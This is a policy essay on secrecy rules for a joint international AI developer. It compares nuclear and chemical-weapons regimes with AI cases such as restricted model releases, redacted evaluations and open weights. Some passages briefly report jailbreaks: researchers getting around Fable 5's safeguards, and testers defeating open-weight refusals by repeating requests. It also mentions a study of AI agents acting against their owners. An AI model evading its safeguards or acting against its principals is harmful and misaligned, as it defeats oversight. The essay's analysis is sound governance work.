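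Another possible explanation for the Dutch silence is a request from the CIA. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister when Khan left and later became prime minister, said in 2005 that the agency had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. The evidence for this is largely Lubbers's own account. If he was right, the United States, which was outside the partnership, influenced how one partner handled a threat to all three.

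The Netherlands was the weakest partner in this affair, but it was a rich, well-run country with a competent security service. The weak point was a subcontractor two steps removed from the company that the Joint Committee supervised. A joint AI developer would have similar subcontractors, such as the firms that maintain its data centres or write its monitoring software. The state where such a firm operates would bear the cost and embarrassment of policing it, while all the members would share the loss if security there failed.

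### Machines that the host may use but not study

Urenco survived the scandal, and by the end of 2012 it supplied nearly 30% of the world market for enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and ran plants in its three founding countries and the United States. The American plant needed a separate treaty because it would put European secrets under another government's jurisdiction. The governments signed one in Washington in July 1992 to cover a joint venture using the European process (umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012)). After an abandoned attempt in Louisiana, the plant opened in Eunice, New Mexico, in June 2010, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*.

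The Americans have the centrifuges but do not know how to make them, because the supplier builds the machines, assembles them at the site and leaves them closed. The industry calls this arrangement a "black box". *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the same approach in a French plant and in Russian sales to China.

According to Alexander Glaser's *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009), the casing hides the centrifuge's rotor, bearings and other delicate parts, and the operator has no reason to open it because the machine needs no maintenance. Even looking inside would not reveal the manufacturing methods and fine tolerances that make a centrifuge reliable. But the operator can easily work out the rotor's speed, how much gas the machine takes and how well it separates the uranium. Over time, the staff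 also learn how to connect the machines and run a modern plant.

Glaser considers the method workable, but in all his examples the recipient already had nuclear weapons and the supplier's trust. The examples therefore do not show whether a sealed machine would withstand a host determined to open it. Glaser also notes that nothing would prevent a host state from nationalizing a multinational plant on its territory. The host would then have working centrifuges but would still not know how to make more.

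France went further than the United States and bought half of the centrifuge maker, Enrichment Technology Company, through Areva, a nuclear group that the French state controlled. Urenco has shared ownership with Areva since 2006. The two owners bought machines from the company and competed to sell enriched uranium. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), holding shares in the company does not by itself entitle anyone to see classified information. A committee of the four governments supervises the arrangement, and it too decides unanimously.

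The Cardiff treaty also closes some of the gaps that Khan exposed. A citizen of any other country needs the committee's agreement to see material graded Confidential or above. The Dutch ignored this rule before, but it is now part of the treaty. A national agency that merely suspects a leak must promptly tell the committee and the other three agencies, and later report what it found and what it has done to prevent another. But the country where the leak happened still runs the investigation.

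### When the host's law claims the results

A 2011 agreement with the United States covered further American plants. Its text, in the UK Government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), addresses a problem created by American law, which treats much information about enrichment as "Restricted Data", whoever produces it. Running a European centrifuge in Idaho could therefore produce information about the centrifuge that is secret under American law, and the machine's owner would need clearance to receive it.

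The solution was a screening procedure:

1. The European side writes a guide to the data it expects the plant to produce, including rare faults, based on experience elsewhere. The American government must accept the guide.
2. Before data go to European staff, an American citizen working for the plant checks that they fall within the guide's ranges.
3. If something falls outside, the plant withholds it. The American government may then consult the Europeans, without showing them the data, to let them prove that they already know it.
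4. The American regulator audits a random sample of what the plant has sent, usually once a year.

If the information really is new, the Europeans do not get it, even though their own machine produced it. The agreement describes this as a remote possibility. Areva obtained a licence for a plant in Idaho but never built it, so the procedure may never have been used. The same legal problem could easily arise with AI. If a jointly owned model running in one member's data centre found a serious software flaw, the discovery might become secret under that member's law before the other owners had heard of it.

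Sealed supply has also caused resentment. In 2008 the United States proposed requiring it for all enrichment exports by members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules. According to the Belfer Center report, Canada objected because it wanted the option of buying centrifuges and improving them to compete. The two governments settled on strict terms for existing designs and looser ones for future technology. In a joint AI developer, a member with ambitious companies of its own would probably make the same complaint, since it would be paying for a model that its engineers could use but not learn from.

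### How chemical weapons inspectors handle other people's secrets

The OPCW, based in The Hague, enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit chemical plants in member states, and companies worry that the inspectors will leave with a valuable formula or process. The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires inspectors to take away only the confidential information they need to do the job. The OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat, must share it internally only on a need-to-know basis and, where possible, store it in a form that does not identify the plant.

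The treaty also limits what inspectors see. During a challenge inspection, which one member demands when it suspects another, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens or let the team inspect only some rooms, which the team picks at random. The state must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that whatever it hid is unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

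*Section M* (2008), the OPCW's handbook for governments, explains that a member has the right to classify the information it submits as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. The full confidentiality policy, which the members revised in 2017 (OPCW (2017)), also covers the release of information and how breaches are handled. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave (OPCW (2015)).

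The OPCW investigates leaks itself, whereas Urenco's governments leave that to the state concerned. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A waiver can lead to a trial only if some country has jurisdiction over the offence. Before the OPCW opened, its Preparatory Commission was advised to ask members to study this question.

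Disputes over a breach of confidentiality that involve both a member state and the organization go to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel appointed by the conference of all members. The commission held its twenty-seventh annual meeting in October 2025 (OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025)). There seems to be no public record of it settling a dispute, so its value as a court is untested. A government that thinks inspectors have mishandled its secrets may prefer to complain privately.

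Internal investigation has a weakness, because the leak may embarrass the managers investigating it. In 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment that cast doubt on the OPCW's findings about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The Director-General ordered an inquiry, which reported in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters, including Russia, said the organization was punishing dissent. The Director-General replied that the two men had lacked much of the evidence. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because some of the disputed material was confidential.

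The OPCW also depends on its host for counter-intelligence. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, caught four Russian officers trying to break into the organization's wireless network from a car parked next door. The OPCW had good rules about who could read a file, but it needed a state to detect the attempted break-in.

### What the IAEA knows, and who tells it

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Under its standard inspection agreement with states without nuclear weapons, the agency may ask only for the information it needs. It may give its Board of Governors, a council of member states, only the details the board needs.

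A state that considers a plant's design especially sensitive can require inspectors to study it on the state's own premises. The agency then keeps no copy, but the state must let inspectors see the design again. States may also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency complained that this seriously hampered its work.

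The IAEA has no spies, but its statute invites members to share any information they think would help. This mattered little while inspectors mainly checked the materials states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme, and the agency became much more interested in intelligence. In February 1993, its board looked at American satellite photographs of two North Korean sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

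The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this change in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). When a government discovers that another state is secretly enriching uranium, publishing the evidence may expose the agent or satellite that provided it, but saying nothing lets the violation continue. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can solve this problem if it can examine the evidence, act on it and keep it confidential.

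To test this, they collected new data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA and analysed every nuclear proliferation case. They found that governments shared more intelligence once the agency could better protect it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to war crimes, trade disputes and foreign investment.

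The increase in sharing fits the theory well. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to it, because the agency's reforms came just after the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Both events gave governments other reasons to share intelligence and gave some states other reasons to give up nuclear projects. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a joint AI developer with a poor security record would receive few warnings about spies.

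Carnegie and Carson also point out a drawback, which is that well-informed states gain subtle influence. They choose what to show the organization, and when. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that American officials believed was a nearly finished reactor. The United States did not brief the IAEA until the following April, when only a cleared site was left to inspect, and the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, protested the delay.

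Suppliers can also be wrong. Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff found that they were forgeries, and ElBaradei told the Security Council in March. An organization with its own experts can therefore catch some bad intelligence, at least when it receives the documents themselves and not a summary. Accused states are less able to check the evidence. In 2008 the agency questioned Iran about documents describing weapons research but could not give it copies of many of them, because the suppliers had not agreed. Iran called the documents fabrications. The agency relied less than UNSCOM had on borrowed staff and equipment, but in this case it still had to present evidence that it could not fully disclose.

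### Which safeguards would work for software

The arrangements differ most in what happens after a leak.

| | Who classifies | Who holds the secret | Who investigates a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco, under the Treaty of Almelo | The state of origin for what it brings in; the Joint Committee for joint work | The company, its contractors and the three states | The state where it happened |
| Sealed centrifuges in the United States | European and American agencies, under agreed principles; American law for data that the plant produces | The manufacturer; the host has only closed machines | The state where it happened |
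| OPCW | The state that submits the information | The inspected plant, with as little as possible going to the secretariat | The Director-General, with a commission for disputes with states |
| IAEA | The agency for its own files; suppliers set conditions on intelligence | The agency, though sensitive designs can stay with the state | The agency |

Urenco's reliance on national investigations is the practice that would work least well for AI. Khan needed about three years to gather what he took, and Pakistan then had to find special steel, buy inverters and build thousands of machines. Glaser estimates that countries have typically needed 15 to 20 years to develop centrifuges, and that outside help saves only a few years. That left time for export controls to have some effect, even after the Dutch had failed to report the breach. Someone who copies model weights has the finished product within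 minutes or hours and needs only enough computers to run it. A prompt report would still help the other members prepare for attacks, but it could not recover the model. The developer would need its own access to records at every site and contractor, so that no government could withhold news of a breach for four years.

Sealing works less well for software too. A thief who opens a stolen centrifuge still has to learn how to manufacture another, but a thief with model weights can just copy them. Encrypted models are the nearest counterpart to sealed centrifuges, and they would share one of the weaknesses Glaser describes, because users learn from how the machine performs. A member that could send a model millions of questions could use the answers to train a rival model.

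The inspectors' practices are easier to adopt. Members' experts could test a dangerous model where it is kept, on the developer's equipment, and take home their conclusions but no copy, much as IAEA inspectors study a sensitive design on a state's own premises. However, the developer should not adopt the OPCW rule that lets a plant's owner cover up equipment. OPCW inspectors allow this because the plant belongs to somebody else. The members of a joint AI developer would own the model, and a manager who could hide parts of it from their testers would be hard to supervise.

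The Cardiff rule that shares carry no right to see secrets could apply unchanged to a jointly owned AI developer. A government could help pay for a model, vote on its use and receive its benefits without ever holding the weights. Areva accepted this rule because it needed a cheaper way to enrich uranium than its ageing plant. A state with a strong AI industry would have less reason to agree.

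## What would a joint AI developer need to keep secret, and for how long?

Members that agreed never to hold the weights would still have to decide what else the developer should keep secret. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), an early attempt at this question by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals seemed good on nearly any view. Sharing code and science also seemed good in the short run, because it spreads useful technology, but he worried about its effect once very powerful AI was close. A developer with a long lead can stop to fix a fault and still stay ahead, but if its rivals have all its code, it may lose the race by stopping.

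A joint AI developer's material can be sorted in the same way:

| Material | Harm from releasing it | Harm from hiding it | Is partial release possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies | Outsiders cannot examine the model, and whoever controls the servers can cut users off | Yes: the developer can run the model for chosen users and keep the file |
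| Training methods | Rivals speed up, and a rich misuser can build a similar model | Outsiders cannot judge how fast the work is moving or how safe it is | Only in part: a trusted reviewer can read everything and publish conclusions |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Detailed records can serve as instructions | Governments and companies get no warning | Yes: scores without transcripts |
| Software flaws the model finds | Attackers use them before a repair exists | The flaws stay open | Yes: the software's maker first, everyone else later |
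| Safety research | Some of it explains how to defeat safeguards | Other developers repeat avoidable mistakes | Yes: working attacks can wait until somebody has blocked them |
| Records of decisions and spending | Suppliers learn what the developer will pay, and rivals learn the size of its next training run | Members and parliaments cannot detect waste or favouritism | Yes: votes and totals now, contract details later |

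### Restricted release: the Mythos models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes the head of the company's testing team as saying the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". It could also write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

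Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 partners use the model on their own code. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The partners benefited from the model without getting its weights, and the owners of important software got a head start over attackers. Nobody can count the attacks this prevented, but showing that many flaws to people who want to repair them was worth a few months of restraint.

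Access from outside the United States was much less assured. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reported on 10 June that the telecoms company BT had become the first British firm to join the project publicly. Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, intended for the general public. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

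The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In a joint AI developer, almost every employee would be foreign to most of the owners, so a similar order from a host state could prevent most of the staff from working there.

Amazon researchers prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic blocked most uses of the technique and promised the government earlier access to future models. After about three weeks, Fable 5 returned to the public. Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with more than 100 companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) describes them as a small group of American firms.

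The next version, Mythos 5.1, widened the gap between American and foreign testers. Anthropic released it to Glasswing partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organizations did get it. Anthropic has not explained the decision. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the earlier Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks. By then the model was about three months old and Anthropic had already replaced it.

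This sequence of events gives states a fair reason to want a model of their own, although one withheld model may not amount to a policy, and OpenAI gave AISI its GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Restricted release can work well as a safety measure, but in 2026 a company and its home government decided who got access.

### Training methods and the METR redactions

Releasing only part of a training method is harder, because a description with enough detail for others to check the method often has enough for them to copy it. The best recent test of this comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2026 Anthropic gave it data on training runs and computing power, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible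 range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own help with the research probably explained most of the speedup.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

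Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the one Bostrom gave for caution about sharing science, and it deserves some weight. If the redacted pages show which techniques doubled the pace, publishing them would help every rival speed up. But the company also had a commercial interest in redacting them, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives.

Private access gave the evaluators information that the public could not see. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it conceded that the true figure might well be above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). After reading that version, the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section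 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had also used non-public evidence to judge an earlier company report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Secrecy on this scale isn't always necessary. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study on whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their owners. The companies withheld nothing that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, except where the report notes otherwise. Evidence of how fast research is moving is more sensitive, because it largely describes what works.

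The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for getting any report at all. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Congress should obtain the full version. The owners of a joint AI developer would have a stronger claim to a full report than Congress does, since they would have paid for the methods, but each additional reader could also leak those methods to a national company.

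### Publishing test scores

AISI has published results about dangerous capabilities without teaching anyone to use them. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

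A bank's security team can learn from those scores that it has less time than it thought. A criminal learns that such attacks are possible, but gets no working method for them. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other governments wanted to learn from the institute's work. The British government planned to publish good practice for testing models that July (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

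The transcripts behind a score need more care than the score itself. If a model helped a tester through the hard steps of making a pathogen, the transcript would be close to a manual. It could remain dangerous for decades, because a pathogen can't be patched the way a software flaw can.

### Software flaws: secrecy with an end date

Security researchers already have a working system for secrets that should expire. They report a flaw privately to the software's maker, then publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits until 30 days after the fix to publish, so that users can install it. Since 2025 it has also named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

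Without the deadline, makers would have little reason to fix a flaw quickly. Publication also helps programmers find the same mistake in other products. Hiding a flaw for longer mostly benefits people who want to exploit it, including security services. A joint AI developer that reported flaws to its members before telling the maker would give each government a list of ways to break into the computer systems of the others' hospitals and ministries, and some of those governments run offensive cyber programmes.

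AI has made the delay between fixing a security flaw and updating users' software more dangerous. When programmers fix open-source software, the change often appears in the public code before users receive the update, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In October 2026 researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Secrecy should therefore last until users have the update. Delivering updates faster is the better remedy, because each day of delay now gives a moderately funded attacker a chance to exploit the flaw.

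There would also be too many flaws for a committee of governments to consider one at a time. Project Glasswing's early partners found thousands within about two months. The developer would need a standing rule to report each flaw directly to the software's maker and start the countdown to public disclosure.

### Safety research, decisions and spending

The developer should generally publish its safety research, because an accident with somebody else's model could hurt its members too, and they gain when rivals copy their safeguards. The main exception is a working jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The developer should keep a jailbreak secret until it has blocked the technique and warned others whose models share the weakness. After the June episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and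 said it would share information about them with the US government.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter in the same episode gave no specific details of its concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic believed the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic may have been wrong, since companies tend to play down faults in their own products. But because the government's reasons stayed hidden, customers who lost the service that evening had no way to judge who was right. A joint AI developer could state publicly that it had restricted a model, who had voted to do so, and what general kind of danger was involved, without publishing the technique.

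Spending needs even less protection. Annual totals reveal little beyond what a rival could estimate from the data centre's size and electricity use. But prices under negotiation should stay private until the parties sign, and a detailed chip order might reveal the size of a training run.

### The argument over open weights

The hardest choice is whether to keep the weights secret, and supporters of openness have several good arguments. Outsiders who have the weights can test claims that the developer would prefer not to examine. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires the weights. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep their data private and adapt the model to their needs, and no company or government can withdraw it. The June order showed why that last point matters. Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that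 security leaders had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the world market.

Openness also spreads power, which a body owned by several states should value. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), links the availability of open AI tools to growing numbers of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on the programming site GitHub. They admit that there is little direct evidence on the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models.

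Their main argument for caution is that a released model has "no undo button". A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, and users can often train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, the safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

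Theft of the weights would do most of the same harm. Open weights could also worsen the racing that Bostrom worries about, because they let a rival start from the leader's latest position, and the leader may respond by cutting safety work to get ahead again.

Much of this dispute depends on how much a release adds to what people can already download. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiers, in which a developer earns the right to release more by demonstrating safety. A European blueprint for a joint developer also includes tiered access. But tiers bind only the developers that adopt them. A careful developer that withholds a model others have already matched loses the benefits of openness and prevents very little harm.

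Publishing too early is a worse mistake than waiting too long, because it cannot be undone, while waiting too long only wastes some months. This is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model with a hazardous capability for as long as no one else has that capability.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

Rival companies usually catch up before open-weight models do. In April 2026, AISI observed record jumps in cyber capability from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies still controlled their models, so the danger increased more when an open-weight model reached the same level.

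In the latest measurement of that delay, from October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on cyber capabilities as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The two organizations used different tests, so the October result doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

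Open models lag by a similar amount in general ability. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public test questions.

One test, a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", gives a rough check. Mythos Preview first completed it in April. About four months later, by 12 August, the American standards agency had recorded a success by Kimi K3, a model whose developer had announced that it would publish the weights at the end of July (NIST (2026)). Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. A capability stops being exclusive gradually, because reliability comes later than the first success.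 The simulation also had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for cyber capabilities. It could be too short for a sudden advance, because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the April jumps. A developer that kept a model unreleased would also have a longer lead, since these figures measure the time between public releases. There is no comparable figure for biology, where difficult laboratory work may delay misuse even after a model is public.

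### What a three-month consultation would leave

If the members consulted each other for three months about each hazardous capability, as Euratom's do about a sensitive finding, they would use up between 43% and 75% of a four-to-seven-month lead. A joint AI developer might also trail the best private companies, especially in its first years, and then it would have less time still:

| Lag of open-weight models | Time left after consultation, if the developer matches the best closed models | Time left if it is three months behind them |
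|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | 3 months | None |
| 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |

The capability could stay secret during the consultation, but the delay would hurt defenders. AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get something similar. If the developer could not share its model with hospitals or power companies until every government had replied, they would lose much of that time. A vote to continue the secrecy might then extend it by only a month.

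The mismatch will grow if research keeps accelerating. If the pace doubles, the field will advance as much during a three-month consultation as it used to in six months.

Consultation makes more sense for questions that stay the same from one model to the next, such as which kinds of user may have early access or what counts as a dangerous biological result. Governments could spend three months on those rules before the developer trained anything.

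### Which secrets are worth keeping

Vetting can take longer than many of these secrets last. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that a standard American government background check can take months or even years, so a capability discovered when a recruit applied might be public before the recruit was cleared. This delay is a good reason to guard a few things permanently instead of assigning secrecy levels to thousands of documents. Some vetting would still make sense, because the developer would always have a newer model to protect.

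The weights of the newest models belong in that small group. They are the only single item that would give a thief the whole model, and access to them can be limited to a few people. Sella Nevo, who led a study on securing weights at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to a leading model's full weights. Protection for an older model could end once a downloadable model matches all its hazardous capabilities, which current evidence suggests would often happen within a year.

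Records that would help someone make a biological weapon also justify strict protection, and for much longer. They should have no automatic release date. The developer can limit the number of these records by not producing or storing details that its testers do not need.

The case for keeping training methods secret is less clear. Secrecy mainly slows rivals, and it becomes less effective as staff change jobs and competitors find other methods. A year of secrecy, renewable only if the developer shows that the method still gives it a lead, would preserve most of the benefit, provided that independent reviewers could read everything in the meantime.

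The developer's other secrets expire too soon, or protect too little, to need clearances and registries. It should disclose software flaws under the 90-day practice, with a short extension while users update. It can withhold jailbreaks until they are fixed. If a model reaches a dangerous level, the developer should disclose that bare fact within days, because defenders need the warning and rivals may demonstrate the same thing within weeks. Safety methods, votes and annual spending can be public from the start.

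## What do existing plans for a joint AI developer propose?

Under most plans for a joint AI developer, the member states' votes would determine which secrets it kept. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European laboratory modelled partly on CERN. It published its design principles in *CERN for AI* (2024), and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned them into a blueprint.

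*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a much larger project led by the United States and includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and warns that it is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

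Seven European governments have begun to set up a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), also called the European Future AI Lab.

| | CERN for AI | MacAskill's plan | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | At first EU and neighbouring states, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The United States and eight other founders; others may buy in | Seven EU states, with the European Commission's support |
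| Votes | Member states keep ultimate control through a board | In proportion to equity, with 52% for the United States | Apparently undecided |
| What becomes public | Open models where that is safe; otherwise licensed weights or access through the laboratory's servers | No duty to publish; releasing weights needs a two-thirds vote | "Open science", so far without detailed rules |
| Security | In-house teams do the sensitive work | "Very strong", but with no named operator | Apparently undecided |
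| Computers | One to five computing sites, separate from a single research hub | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | The members' public computing centres |

### Two tracks in one laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues borrow much of their laboratory's structure from ARPA, the American agency that gives programme directors money and wide freedom to hire outside teams for ambitious research. The laboratory's programme directors would fund universities and companies in the same way. It would also employ in-house teams, partly because close collaboration is easier to keep secure. This division applies the 2024 report's principle of being open "where responsible" and secure "where necessary".

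The division depends on someone recognizing sensitive work early. Suppose a university group funded through the open track finds a training method that makes a small model very good at breaking into computers. The method should now be handled by the in-house teams, but a dozen students have already read it and the university's servers hold copies. Euratom has the same weakness, because its secrecy procedure starts only after the Commission notices a danger. A laboratory with two tracks would need to check outside projects regularly, even when their directors hadn't asked for help.

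A board of member representatives would guard the laboratory's mission. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served that mission and the other on building and releasing larger models. The experts would give some of their feedback in public, but the member states would keep ultimate control.

The proposed legal form is a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create under its own treaty to run a research programme. Unlike CERN, the laboratory would not be a treaty organization. The EU's Council of ministers creates joint undertakings and can amend their rules, which would be much quicker than getting every CERN member to accept an amendment. But Britain, Switzerland and Canada have no seat in that Council, so they could sit on the laboratory's board but would have no vote on its founding rules.

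Britain and Canada also belong to the Five Eyes group, so they would have closer intelligence ties with the United States than with most of their laboratory partners. These ties need not lead to leaks, but the other members would probably want a written rule on what the two countries could pass on. The blueprint's membership tiers would let more countries join later without seeing the most sensitive technology. The founders could also end up in different tiers if they came to disagree about whom to trust.

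### How far the release rules depart from CERN's

Under the blueprint's release policy, the laboratory would publish the weights of models it judged safe, license the weights of riskier models to selected users, and keep the riskiest models on its own servers, where outsiders could use but not copy them.

Only the first step would clearly satisfy CERN's Article II. Licensing would not, unless anyone could get a licence on the same terms. It is debatable whether access through servers would satisfy it.

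The bigger departure is that this laboratory could choose what to publish, whereas CERN's convention requires it to publish its results. A researcher who wanted a model's weights would have to persuade the laboratory that the model was safe enough. That is a sensible change for models with hazardous capabilities, but the laboratory could easily apply it too widely, and would have a financial reason to do so. Petropoulos and colleagues list technology licensing among its sources of income. If a model earned money under licence, that income might lead managers to judge the model more dangerous than they otherwise would. The founders could reduce this temptation by having people with no responsibility for the budget assess the danger.

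Of the three steps, licensing the weights also gives up the most security for what it achieves. The weights could be stolen from any licensee, and the laboratory can no longer switch the model off. A hospital that runs a licensed model on its own machines gains privacy and independence, so licensing is worthwhile for models that would do only moderate harm if they leaked. If a model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a leak from one careless hospital would have nearly the same effect as publishing the weights.

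The blueprint departs from CERN's rule mostly because its laboratory would develop general-purpose AI, whereas CERN's founders chose a field with few secrets. The blueprint estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, enough to build models whose weights would be well worth stealing.

### An American majority

MacAskill models his proposed organization on Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The new organization would have nine founders, made up of the Five Eyes countries and four others, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they make essential parts of the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member.

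Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its approval. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 computing operations over a model's training and lets the project change it. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and cheap, restricted use of the models. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development.

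Equity would be divided as follows:

- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that respect the limit on training, share 10%. Half of it is split equally and half by population.
- Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies' shares carry no vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States holds on its own. MacAskill wants a larger majority for major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The main text requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders for these decisions, while the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

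Any country with more than 1% of the investment gets a seat on the board of governors. The eight smaller founders would each get a seat if they divided their 15% equally, since each would have just under 1.9%. But if they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1%, so a founder could be left off the board.

### When could the United States decide alone?

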